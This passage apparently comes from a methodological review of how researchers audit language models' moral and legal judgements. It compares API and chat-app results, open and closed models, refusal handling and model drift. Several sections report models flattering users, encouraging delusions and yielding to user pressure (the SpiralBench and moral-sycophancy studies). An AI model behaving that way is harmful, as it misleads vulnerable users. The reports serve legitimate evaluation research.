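If hidden instructions caused the gap, adding them to an API request should reproduce the app's answers. Wang and colleagues tried this for five systems, using texts circulated as the providers' system prompts. Test-retest agreement fell almost to the level in the apps, which suggests that a long system prompt makes answers less consistent.

The scores did not move towards the app's in the same way. Wang and colleagues report an average distance between the API and the app of 6.5 points without the added prompt and 6.4 with it. Averaging their published results for each system and benchmark gives smaller distances, 3.8 points without the prompt and 4.2 with it, but again the prompt did not bring the scores closer.

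On the moral disputes, the added prompt brought GPT-5.4 Thinking close to the app's result and made almost no difference to Sonnet. It made Gemini Fast more sycophantic than the app, and moved Opus and GPT-5.3 Instant further from the app's results. It also lowered GPT-5.3 Instant's score on a sentence-completion benchmark from 88% to 63%, while the app scored 91%. The prompts clearly affected the answers, so the most likely explanations are that the circulated texts were incomplete or out of date, or that something else in the app counteracts them.

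The team also changed the temperature, a related sampling setting and the amount of reasoning. The sampling changes had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight tests, where it moved GPT-5.4's score by about two points. These results are weak evidence about moral judgement, because the team tried these settings only on the stereotype and sentence-completion benchmarks, where the gaps were already small. The team also did not try a system prompt with Haiku, so the largest gap in the study is one of the least explained.

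A simpler explanation is that the two routes ran different snapshots, since Wang and colleagues could only approximately match the apps' models to the API's. They call this a central limitation and don't attribute the gap to any particular part of the app. If the app's "Haiku 4.5" had different weights from the API's, the two might disagree whatever the prompt and settings.

The way an app displays an answer can also affect a measurement. *Challenges of Auditing*, a health study from 2026, found that every GPT-5.4 answer in ChatGPT began with a short preamble about how the model intended to proceed, while the API's answers had none. The preamble would distort a comparison of length and could cause errors in a program that looks for the verdict at the start of a reply. It probably didn't affect the Reddit result, since Wang and colleagues' program found a verdict in nearly every reply from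 both the API and the chat interface.

### Other audits found gaps in both directions

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the API and the chat interface over whole conversations. They took 14 opening messages from the benchmark SpiralBench, in which a user voices conspiracy theories, shows signs of mania or explores pseudo-science. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. They ran each opening with two versions of ChatGPT through both routes, for a total of 56 conversations. For the chat interface, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

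Two assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or encouraging a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. ChatGPT-4o did better in the app, averaging 7.4 points of harmful behaviour per turn against 12.7 through the API. ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.26 in the app and 1.95 through the API, a difference too small to mean much. Its score for helpful behaviour was lower in the app (3.22 against 5.05), but this difference is also uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per route.

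Kirgis and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT app could have had its own instructions, filters or fine-tuning, even though OpenAI described the API models in this study as the ones that ChatGPT itself used. OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations to another model, and nothing indicated that the API did the same. This could explain why ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help about 40 times as often in the app as through the API.

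Long conversations are closer to real use, but they make the comparison less exact. Only the opening message was identical on both routes, because the simulated user then replied to what the model wrote. ChatGPT-4o encouraged delusions much more through the API at the start, but after about 15 turns the two routes were similar. A test with a single question could therefore have overstated the difference for long conversations.

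Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, looked at moderation, meaning refusals, warnings and evasive answers. They sent 100 statements about subjects such as religion, politics and hate speech to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes, and concluded that the apps consistently moderated more. How well the data support this depends on who judged the replies:

| Judge | Gemini: app more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: app more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
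|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, judging together | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 9% | 18% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 6% | 78% | 5% |

By the human judges' ratings, the API and the app differed by two statements out of 100 for each company. A program that classified the replies one at a time found Gemini's API more moderated than its app (89% against 78%) and found the reverse for ChatGPT (26% against 86%). The team collected only one reply per statement and route, so some of the differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Lipphardt and colleagues have better evidence that the replies differed in length. Gemini's replies were 34% longer through the API, while ChatGPT's were about twice as long in the app.

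In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific reliability of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. The claim starts from accepted ideas in evolutionary biology and ends by treating migration as a genetic threat. The models rated two control statements, one sound and one long refuted, about as expected. These are some of the average ratings for the disputed claim:

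| Model | When | API | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | November 2025 | 34.7 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | November 2025 | 25.0 | Refused all 15 times |

Grok's scores through the API and the app agreed in November but were almost 70 points apart in February. The app's average of 5.5 came from 13 replies of a bare 0 and two of 40 and 42, so it doesn't represent a settled low rating. The reply that gave 40 also gave a 0 after it. Scarso and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown, partly because Grok's reasoning modes gave moderate scores in the same app. Whether or not it was a breakdown, a researcher who had checked in November that the API matched the app would have been wrong to rely on that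 check in February.

The API runs used a temperature of 0, but the apps gave no control over it. Gemini 3 Pro answered 15 every time through the API and anything from 15 to 60 in the app, and some of that spread may come from the temperature. Temperature is a less likely reason for Claude's refusals. Claude Opus 4.1 always answered 25 through the API, but in the app it refused every time, objecting that a score would lend scientific credibility to an ideologically loaded claim. A study that averaged only the valid scores would miss these refusals, which are the most important difference between the API and the app.

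The results in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues, 2026) are much harder to interpret. The paper reports that seven models scored lower for hostility and aggression on psychological questionnaires through the API than in the apps. But the app answers came from 15 volunteers' own accounts, in products with memory. The prompts also differed. Through the API, the models were told to give the first answer that came to mind, while in the apps they were told to give an accurate answer that matched their state. Two models that the paper names for the apps, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5-mini, aren't in its list of API models. Any of these differences could have changed the scores, so the comparison isn't good evidence about the effect of the route itself.

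The direction of the difference between API and app results varies by company, model, subject and date, so researchers can't predict what an app's users will see by applying a standard correction to API results. They have to test the app, and test it again after it changes.

### What sits between the user and the model

An outsider can change some parts of a chat product, switch off others and only guess at the rest. Memory, for example, is easy to switch off and easy to test by giving two accounts different histories and asking both the same question. The table lists the main parts and what can be learned about each from these audits.

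| Part of the product | What an outsider can do | Evidence from the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Add a circulated version to API requests; can't read or remove the original | Made answers less consistent, but didn't reproduce the app's scores |
| Sampling and reasoning | Adjust some settings in the API; choose a mode in the app | Little effect on two benchmarks; not tested on moral dilemmas |
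| Tools, such as web search | Usually switch them on or off | Wang and colleagues kept them off, so their effect is unknown |
| Memory and personal settings | Switch them off, or fill them on purpose | Fedorinina and colleagues left memory on, but other things differed too |
| Filters | Compare refusals and warnings; can't switch off the app's filters | Small differences according to human judges |
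| Routing to a model or server | Change account, session or time; can't see the route | No clear difference between accounts on the stereotype benchmark |
| Account tier | Pay for another plan | No comparison of real free and paid accounts |
| Model weights | Choose a name in the menu; can't confirm what runs | Unknown |

An outsider can therefore measure the combined effect of these parts fairly well, but can rarely tell which part caused it. Wang and colleagues kept tools and memory off to make the comparison fair. Many users leave them on, so the difference between an API study and everyday use could be larger or smaller than 3.4 points.

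Account tier needs more study. Wang and colleagues used one paid plan per company, while Scarso and colleagues used the free versions of the apps. *AI conversation audit* (Scherr, 2026) simulated free and paid tiers of ChatGPT by sending health questions to three models through the API, all with the same system prompt. The models for higher tiers gave longer, easier to read and less warm answers. These results show how the models differ, but they may not match what free and paying users see, since a plan may also change the tools, filters and routing. The same experiment would be simple to design with real accounts, and running it on moral and legal questions would show whether people who can't pay get different answers about their own conduct or rights.

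### What the audits cover, and what they leave out

In Wang and colleagues' study, only the Reddit disputes test moral judgement directly. Klem and Peters used the same kind of paired dispute and also found that the companies' apps gave different rates from their APIs. Both results concern everyday quarrels with two possible labels, so they don't show whether an app would change the answers to the trolley problem, the kidney scenarios or the chairman experiment.

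The other audits are less directly relevant to moral judgement. Kirgis and colleagues measured how models treat a vulnerable user, and Lipphardt and colleagues measured how readily models answer. Scarso and colleagues told the models to ignore moral considerations, although Claude refused partly on moral grounds. Fedorinina and colleagues measured scores on personality and symptom questionnaires, which are a poor guide to a model's verdicts.

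None of these audits compared legal judgement through the API and through the chat interface. Wang and colleagues' knowledge benchmark includes questions about law, but they have factual answers, and the published score combines them with five other fields. The closest legal study is *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), which found that 58.4% of chatbot responses gave the kind of advice that US courts reserve for licensed lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and it includes any such advice, whether or not it was sound.

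The app and the API may give different answers to legal questions. An app with web search could look up a current statute that the model alone could not reproduce. It could also find the published judgment in a case that a researcher was using as a test, so its answer would not reflect the model's own judgement. The audit of legal advice found that chatbots were more likely to give such advice when the prompt mentioned a jurisdiction, and a saved memory of where the user lives might have a similar effect. A legal audit would therefore need to run the app both with and without search and memory.

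### Limits on automated testing

Wang and colleagues warn that the platforms' terms of service may restrict browser automation, even for research, so anyone who repeats or extends their audit could face legal or practical obstacles. They advise users of their published software to follow the applicable terms and laws. In their own audit, they asked at most 150 questions every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they hit a platform's limit.

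Technical barriers also limit testing through the apps. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the apps, but the sites blocked their program, so they entered the prompts by hand. Scarso and colleagues also entered prompts by hand, which is one reason they collected 15 answers from an app, compared with 20 or more from the API.

These limits make some of the best methods for testing moral judgement impractical in an app. Huang sent 1.35 million requests through APIs to vary the wording, the scale and the order of the answers. At 150 questions every three hours, a single account would need about three years to send that many, and the provider would almost certainly have replaced the model by then. An audit of an app has to use fewer dilemmas, wordings or repetitions, and each of these reductions makes it harder to tell an effect of the app from an effect of the question.

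## Comparing closed models with open ones

Differences in results between closed and open-weight models are harder to explain than differences between a single developer's app and API, because the models usually come from different developers and often differ in size and age too.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so the model gives the same probabilities to "yes" and "no" before and after release. If open-weight models as a group judge differently from closed ones, the cause must be something that tends to accompany openness, such as who trained the models or how researchers run them.

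Researchers still often report results as if being open or closed itself explained how a model behaves. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. On dilemmas about sanctity and authority, open models gave in to pressure from the user about 46% of the time, while closed ones generally stayed below 20%. But six of the eight open models it lists had 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer, and small models may be easier to sway. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) simulated jury deliberation, with GPT-4o representing the closed "paradigm" and Llama 4 Scout the open one. With only one model of each kind, nobody can separate the effect of openness from the effects of other differences between OpenAI and Meta.

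Two larger studies, one moral and one legal, give enough detail to check whether openness explains their results.

### Adding context to a dilemma

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* introduces a dataset called Contextual MoralChoice, built from the ambiguous scenarios in the MoralChoice survey. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Each scenario has up to three variations. The variations of the hostage scenario add that the killing could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, describe the hostages' terrified screams, or replace the hostages with "your family".

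They tested 22 chat models. Seven were closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and fifteen were open-weight models built by Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek or adapted from Mistral's. For each text they computed the marginal action likelihood of breaking the moral rule, here the rule against killing, and then the change caused by the added context:

shift = P(breaks the rule, with context) − P(breaks the rule, without context)

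If 30% of a model's answers support killing the leader in the original scenario and 42% do when the hostages are its user's family, the shift is 12 percentage points. Nearly all the models shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points.

The table shows averages for the 108 scenarios that had all three variations. A near-even choice is one where the model breaks the rule in 40–60% of its answers. The last two columns split the open models by size, which the developers of the closed models don't disclose.

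| | Closed (7 models) | Open (15) | Open, under 10 billion parameters (11) | Open, larger (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule without added context | 31% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Near-even choices | 6% | 14% | 17% | 6% |
| Shift from consequences (points) | 9.1 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 11.9 |
| Shift from emotion (points) | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Shift from family ties (points) | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 9.5 |

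The researchers conclude that closed models are more decisive and respond more to emotion and relationships, probably because of their developers' safety training. But the larger open models were as decisive as the closed ones and responded even more to emotion and family ties. The open average differs mainly because eleven of the fifteen open models are small. Size doesn't explain every difference, since the four larger open models still broke the rule more often than closed models without added context and responded more to consequences, though four models is a small sample.

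The study also found that newer open models, such as those in the Llama and DeepSeek families, were more sensitive to context than older ones, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive. GPT-5.1, for example, shifted by about 4 to 5 points, compared with averages of 7 to 10 for OpenAI's models.

In the open families, however, newer models were often much bigger. The oldest DeepSeek model had 7 billion parameters and the two newest had 671 billion. In the Llama family, the oldest model, Llama 2, refused or gave invalid answers far more often than any other model in the study. The MoralChoice rule counts a question form without a valid answer as 0.5, so if Llama 2 refused both versions of a dilemma, its shift on that form was zero, even if the context would have affected its answer. Later Llama models could look more sensitive to context partly because they answered more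 often.

### Strong and weak advocates before a model judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) studied a tension in the work of judges, who should listen to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. In each trial, a judge model read the facts and one argument per side, each by a different advocate, and named the winner.

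Each advocate argued for either side at random. If a judge ignored the arguments, any two advocates should therefore win about equally often. Suttle and Lillis measure how far the results depart from that:

pairwise persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| ÷ 2n

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. If one wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is |75 − 25| ÷ 200, or 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every trial. Population persuadability is the sum of the absolute differences in wins for all six pairs of advocates, divided by twice the total number of trials. A score of 0.11 means that the more successful advocate in each pair won about 61% of the time on average.

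Chance also raises the score, because the formula counts an imbalance in favour of either advocate. A judge that tossed a coin would average about 0.04 with 100 trials per pair, so scores near 0.1 are only about 0.06 above the level expected from chance.

The study tested 20 set-ups, mostly pairs that ran the same model with more and less reasoning. The persuadability column covers trials in which the advocates had seen a summary of the real arguments and trials in which they hadn't. The last two columns come from follow-up experiments, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro.

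| Judges | Set-ups | Population persuadability | Average | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Verdict changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed | 6 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.11 | 11–18% | 7–19% |
| Large open | 4 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.17 | 16–26% | 74–93% |
| Small closed | 6 | 0.08–0.20 | 0.14 | 22–58% | 29–82% |
| Small open | 4 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.12 | 28–38% | 72–86% |

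Every large open set-up was more persuadable than every large closed one, but among small models the closed set-ups were more persuadable on average. This suggests that openness itself does not make a model persuadable, since the effect should then appear at both sizes.

A judge model can also score low on persuadability either because it reaches its own verdict on the case or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest score, but its verdict changed in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, so its low score doesn't reflect independent judgement.

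The one-sided experiment helps distinguish between the two explanations. Each model first decided the case without any arguments, then received GPT-5.1's argument for the other side. Large closed models rarely changed their verdict and large open ones usually did, which is the widest gap between the groups in the study. But when the conversation also included the model's own first answer, the clearest division was between Claude and the other closed models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% or 66% of trials, depending on its reasoning setting. The large open models did so in 46–69%, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini in only 6–11%.

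The choice of advocates is another problem, because each of the three large closed judges in the main experiment was also an advocate, while no open model argued a case. Claude might favour its own style of argument. It would then give GPT-5.1, usually the strongest advocate, fewer wins and so appear less persuadable. Repeating the trials with open-weight advocates would show whether this matters.

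### What else differs between the groups

Developers differ within the closed and open groups as well as between them. Kirgis suspected that models from the same provider resemble one another because of fine-tuning. Among open-weight models of similar size, Huang found that reasoning reduced the inconsistency between question forms from 0.40 to 0.18 in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B but left it about the same in Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Huang declined to draw any conclusion about open-weight models in general from these two.

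Size is hard to match when one side keeps it secret. Suttle and Lillis classed Qwen3-32B as large and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small as small, so the line between their open groups is a narrow one. Their large closed models may be many times bigger than Qwen3-32B. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tried to control for size statistically across 106 models:

value score = β₀ + β₁ log(size) + β₂ (chat or base) + β₃ (family) + error

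Each β is the estimated effect of one characteristic with the others held constant. The researchers had to estimate the size of closed models, and they listed DeepSeek and Kimi as closed, although their developers have published weights for major models. Researchers couldn't simply add openness to this equation. If every model in a family is open, or every one is closed, the family already determines the label, and the data can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of family.

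The models in Contextual MoralChoice range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. The closed group includes no model as old as Llama 2, so its average may partly reflect two more years of progress in training. Release dates matter less in the legal study, whose model judges were all released in 2025.

Reasoning settings can produce differences as large as those between closed and open models. In the trials without the real arguments, switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's persuadability from 0.15 to 0.20, while the large closed and large open averages differed by about 0.06. The settings also weren't equivalent across models. In one set-up, Qwen and DeepSeek ran with reasoning off, but the lower setting for Claude Sonnet and Gemini still allowed 1,024 tokens of reasoning. In the moral study, reasoning was off wherever possible, and its effect was checked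 on two models. GPT-5.1 hardly changed, but Qwen3-8B's shift from consequences fell with reasoning on, from 17.5 points to 11.6, a change about three times the difference between the open and closed averages.

Researchers usually know the numerical precision of open models but not of closed ones. The moral study loaded open-weight models with 16-bit numbers, or 8-bit for the very largest, but the precision OpenAI and Anthropic used was unknown. It didn't run any model at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, so it gives no estimate of how precision affects verdicts. Commercial hosts can also run the same open model at different precisions.

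Safety filters probably had little effect on the results of these two studies, because few answers were missing. Suttle and Lillis discarded 35 trials out of 24,000, all from small models, and most models in the moral study refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time. Filters could have a large effect on more sensitive subjects.

Default instructions are easier to overlook. Some open-weight models come with a template that inserts a standard system message when the researcher leaves the system prompt blank. A researcher who does this for every model may therefore be sending them different texts. Neither study measured how much this changes the models' verdicts.

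### Counting developers

Contextual MoralChoice contains 887 texts. Each of 22 models answered each text 60 times, giving about 1.17 million answers, but only six main developers built the models, so the sample size for a claim about openness is closer to six.

*From Prompts to Constructs* points out that repeated answers from one model aren't independent. The same reasoning applies to different models from the same developer. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini probably share much of their training data and methods, so the second adds little independent evidence about closed models.

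The study's results for rule-breaking without added context show how much this matters:

| Developer | Weights | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed | 29% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 34% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Open | 36% |
| Mistral | Open | 43% |
| Meta | Open | 47% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 47% |

The two closed developers have the two lowest rates of rule-breaking, the clearest split possible among six developers. If openness had nothing to do with rule-breaking, they would still have either the two lowest or the two highest rates 13% of the time, because 2 of the 15 ways to choose two developers from six are that extreme. An ordinary *t*-test gives a probability of about 0.15% for so large a difference, but it overstates the evidence because it treats the 22 models as independent and so counts each developer several times.

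Testing more developers would reduce the 13% probability of a perfect split by chance. With four closed and four open developers, the probability would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. Testing more dilemmas would make each developer's rate more precise but would not affect this probability. Even a perfect split among eight developers would not show that openness was the cause, because the closed developers might also have the largest models.

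Models from different developers aren't fully independent, since developers train on overlapping text and adapt each other's work. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) detects some of these relationships by using weights to test whether two models were trained separately. Its 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture fall into six groups of related models, so a survey of all 21 could look broad while mostly testing variants of six originals.

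Statistical methods can account for clustering, but they need enough clusters. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), statistical models that nest answers within each language model need about 20 language models for stable estimates. With very few independent language models, researchers should describe the ones they tested and not generalise to others. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes showing that some model does something, which takes one example, from making a claim about all models. Researchers can say that DeepSeek V3.1 was more persuadable than GPT-5.1 in these trials without sampling developers, but they would need a sample of developers to say that open models are more persuadable.

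### Open and closed models from one developer

Comparing a closed model with an open one from the same developer removes part of the problem. Google makes the closed Gemini and the open-weight Gemma, and OpenAI makes the closed GPT models and the open-weight gpt-oss. Neither Contextual MoralChoice nor the legal study includes such a pair.

Other studies include both closed and open models without matching them in size or role. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* uses Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as main models, Gemma 3 4B as a deliberately small comparison, and gpt-oss-120b only in an auxiliary role. If Gemma did worse than Gemini in this design, its smaller size would be the likely explanation.

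*MoReBench* (2025) comes closer, because it scored the reasoning traces of both OpenAI families against the same criteria. The last column gives the length-corrected score in points per 1,000 characters.

| Model | Weights | Score | Average length (characters) | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 61.3 | 3,895 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 64.0 | 4,492 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 nano | Closed | 60.9 | 4,983 | 12.2 |
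| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 57.7 | 2,338 | 24.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 50.8 | 1,272 | 39.9 |

The closed models lead on the ordinary score, but the open ones lead once scores are corrected for length. Which group reasons better therefore depends on whether a reader values coverage or brevity. The lengths may not be comparable if a closed model returned only a summary, and gpt-oss-120b, the grader, also graded its own output.

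These pairs still differ in size, release date and purpose. Researchers could hold the weights constant by testing one open model both on their own machine and through its developer's service, but that would measure the effect of how the model is accessed rather than the effect of openness.

### Measurements that only some models allow

Researchers may not be able to measure two models' answers in the same way, even when both models receive the same question. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) compared 20 models with surveys of moral attitudes in 64 countries. It gave each model two scores for every combination of country and topic. For one, the model reasoned briefly and stated a number from −1 to 1. The other used log-probabilities to compare statements of the form "In this country, divorce is right" and "In this country, divorce is wrong", using five such pairs of judgements.

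The team could read log-probabilities directly from models on its own machines and from some APIs. Where an API hid them, it asked the model for a single token 20 times and estimated:

log-probability ≈ log((times the target token appeared + 1) ÷ (20 + 2))

This estimate is much coarser. Suppose a model gives "right" a probability of 1% and "wrong" a probability of 0.1%, with the rest spread over other words. The true log-probabilities differ by 2.3, a clear preference for "right". But about 80% of the time, 20 samples would contain neither word. Both estimates would then be log(1/22), or −3.1, and would show no preference. A single token also can't capture a longer phrase such as "never justifiable". The main results table lists the scores for all 20 models together without marking which ones are estimates, so a gap between an open and a closed model could come from the difference in scoring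 method.

The stated numbers are a fairer basis for comparison, because every model can give one. They also matched the surveys better for all 20 models. On one of the two surveys, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 for Anthropic's three closed models, a wider spread than the 0.70 to 0.83 for the six open models run locally, which came from five developers.

The choice of measurement can also limit which models a study includes. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether models' rankings of moral wrongs are transitive. In a transitive ranking, if betrayal is worse than cheating and cheating is worse than disrespect, then betrayal is worse than disrespect. They used the probabilities of the first token of each answer, so they had to leave out Claude, which doesn't provide them, and switch reasoning off in the other models, because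 reasoning comes before the answer.

The open-weight DeepSeek gave a consistent ranking in 9 of 12 sets of vignettes, almost as many as GPT-5.2 with 10. But GPT-5.2 was decisive in six sets and DeepSeek in none, where decisive means choosing in line with one ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair. The study's sample of closed models leaves out one of the main developers, and its method can't be used on current models that always reason before answering.

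Researchers could reduce this problem by sampling every model repeatedly and using log-probabilities as a check. On open-weight models, they can do both and measure how far the sampled estimates fall from the real values. They could then use that difference to estimate the error for closed models, where only sampling is possible.

### What researchers can learn from open weights

Open weights let researchers investigate the causes of a model's judgements, which they can only guess at from a closed model's answers. For example, Cheung and colleagues compared a Llama chat model with its base model and linked its bias towards inaction to chatbot training.

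Several chat models can also share a base model. Contextual MoralChoice includes three built on Mistral 7B: Mistral's own, Hugging Face's Zephyr and OpenHermes. The researchers tested whether emotional details shifted each model's judgements in the same scenarios where they shifted people's. The correlations were about 0 for Mistral's version, 0.22 for Zephyr and 0.61 for OpenHermes. With only 20 scenarios, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that later training can change how models with the same base respond to context.

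Researchers can also read an open model's internal activations. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which a simple linear classifier could identify moral foundations from activations, especially in the middle layers. This shows that the activations contain this information, though the model may not use it when it answers.

Changing the activations is a stronger test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers behind Contextual MoralChoice subtracted the activations for each original dilemma from those for the version with added context. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the context had moved the model more, and so obtained a direction for each kind of context. They then added a multiple of that direction while the model answered new dilemmas:

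new activation = old activation + α × direction

They also rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α strengthened the effect of context and a negative one weakened it. For consequences, the fitted shift was 8.9 points at α = 0 and fell by 2.2 points for each unit decrease in α, so at α = −5 it was about −2 points and the added consequences no longer pushed the model towards breaking the rule. The change lowered scores on tests of general ability and ethics by 1 to 3 points.

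Only OpenAI and Anthropic can run this experiment on their closed models. For outsiders, the nearest substitute is a system prompt, which for consequences reduced the shift more than changing the activations did. But a prompt's strength can't be set with a number like α, and testing one tells us less about what happens inside the network. The experiment also covers only one small model, so it can't show that GPT-5.1 handles context in the same way.

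### When answers are missing

Comparisons become less certain when one model refuses more often than another. Suppose a researcher asks a closed model 100 times whether an act is acceptable and gets 40 valid answers, of which 30 approve. The approval rate among valid answers is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. But the other 60 requests could have gone either way:

lowest possible rate = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

highest possible rate = (30 + 60) ÷ 100 = 90%

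Now suppose an open-weight model gives 98 valid answers and approves in 60. Its approval rate must lie between 60% and 62%. The closed model appears to approve more often, at 75%, but its true rate could be about 30 points lower or higher than the open model's. A larger sample wouldn't narrow that range if the closed model kept refusing at the same rate. Deployed models can give few usable answers. In Almeida and colleagues' deception experiment, Claude 2.1 gave a usable answer to only 27% of requests.

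Replacing missing answers with a neutral value hides the uncertainty. Counting each one as half an approval would give the closed model an approval rate of 60%, almost the same as the open one's. Mohammadi and colleagues similarly entered 0, the midpoint of their scale, when their program could not read a model's rating. They also limited replies to 150 tokens, which could cut off a long reply before the rating, and they don't report how often the program failed to read one.

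The range from 30% to 90% applies when a researcher wants to know what the model would have said if it had answered. No data are missing if the aim is to measure what users receive, since 30% get approval, 10% get disapproval and 60% get no verdict.

### Comparing products or comparing models

An official choosing a system to help decide benefit appeals needs to compare products as supplied. Each candidate should run with the reasoning mode, filters and instructions the office would use, and refusals should count as results.

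Suttle and Lillis designed their study partly with such a buyer in mind, so they tested a wide range of available models and settings. If the official is choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, it doesn't matter that the models differ in size and training as well as openness. The official can weigh the difference in persuadability against the security advantages of running a model in-house. The result is much weaker evidence about the next open-weight model, which may come from another developer or be far larger.

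To test whether two developers' training has produced different moral leanings, a scientist needs to match the models' settings. The models should receive identical texts, including any default system message, in the same question forms, and run at the same temperature with comparable reasoning. The scientist should also switch off filters where possible and report the range of results that missing answers could have produced. Contextual MoralChoice comes closer to this design, but doing so meant running several models with reasoning off, although their developers normally supply them with it on.

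Matching settings is also becoming harder as providers remove temperature controls and the option to turn reasoning off. Researchers can turn reasoning on for every model instead, but "medium effort" on one service is not exactly equivalent to a budget of 8,192 tokens on another.

Comparing a hosted product, with its filters and default reasoning, to a bare open-weight model with reasoning off helps neither a buyer nor a scientist. The buyer wouldn't use the open model in that form, and the scientist can't separate the effects of training from those of the settings. It would be more informative to compare the models on the same dilemmas twice, once as products and once under matched settings. If a gap appears between the products but disappears under matched settings, the settings or filters probably caused it. If it remains, the models themselves probably differ, and the next step is to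 look at their size and training before attributing the gap to openness.

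## Which model answered, and whether the study can be repeated

Matched settings make two models comparable on the day of the test, but someone who repeats the comparison a year later may get a different result, even with identical prompts. The developer may have reassigned the model's name to a newer snapshot or retired the old one, the host may run altered weights, or the same model may answer an identical request differently.

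### The same name, a different model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included 1,506 opinion poll questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of these questions in March but only 22.1% in June. In June it sometimes replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions both times, but 27% of its opinions changed. Rerunning the same version changed only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so variation between runs explains little of the 27%.

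Some drift affects only the form of an answer. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put its answer in square brackets, and it followed the instruction 99.5% of the time in March but 0.5% in June. The June version still used the brackets but capitalised the first letter. A script that searched for "[yes]" would have recorded a sharp drop in valid responses, even if every verdict had stayed the same.

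OpenAI offered both of those versions under dated names, so a researcher could choose between them. An undated name doesn't allow that choice. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for "gpt-5-chat-latest" with results that the SpiralBench project had collected under the same name in August. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour towards a user with delusions. In October, that ratio was roughly reversed. GPT-5 graded both sets of results. Human graders found a smaller imbalance in October, about 2.6 to 1, so the size of the reversal depends on the grader. A difference in procedure probably didn't cause the reversal, because ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same two dates.

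Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. News could change the answers to some questions, but the rest should have had the same answer throughout the campaign, so a shift in those answers probably meant that the model or the service had changed. The team found gradual drift and sudden shifts, some matching announced updates and others with no known explanation. A legal study could likewise mix questions about settled law with questions about an area where courts are still ruling.

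App users have even less information about updates. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, used the Mistral, Gemini and Claude apps twice a day for 30 days. The prompts asked for the long-term effect on Americans of 40 presidential actions, from −5 to +5, and of 15 possible reforms. Three of the services changed during the month:

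| Service | When | What a user could notice | Change in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
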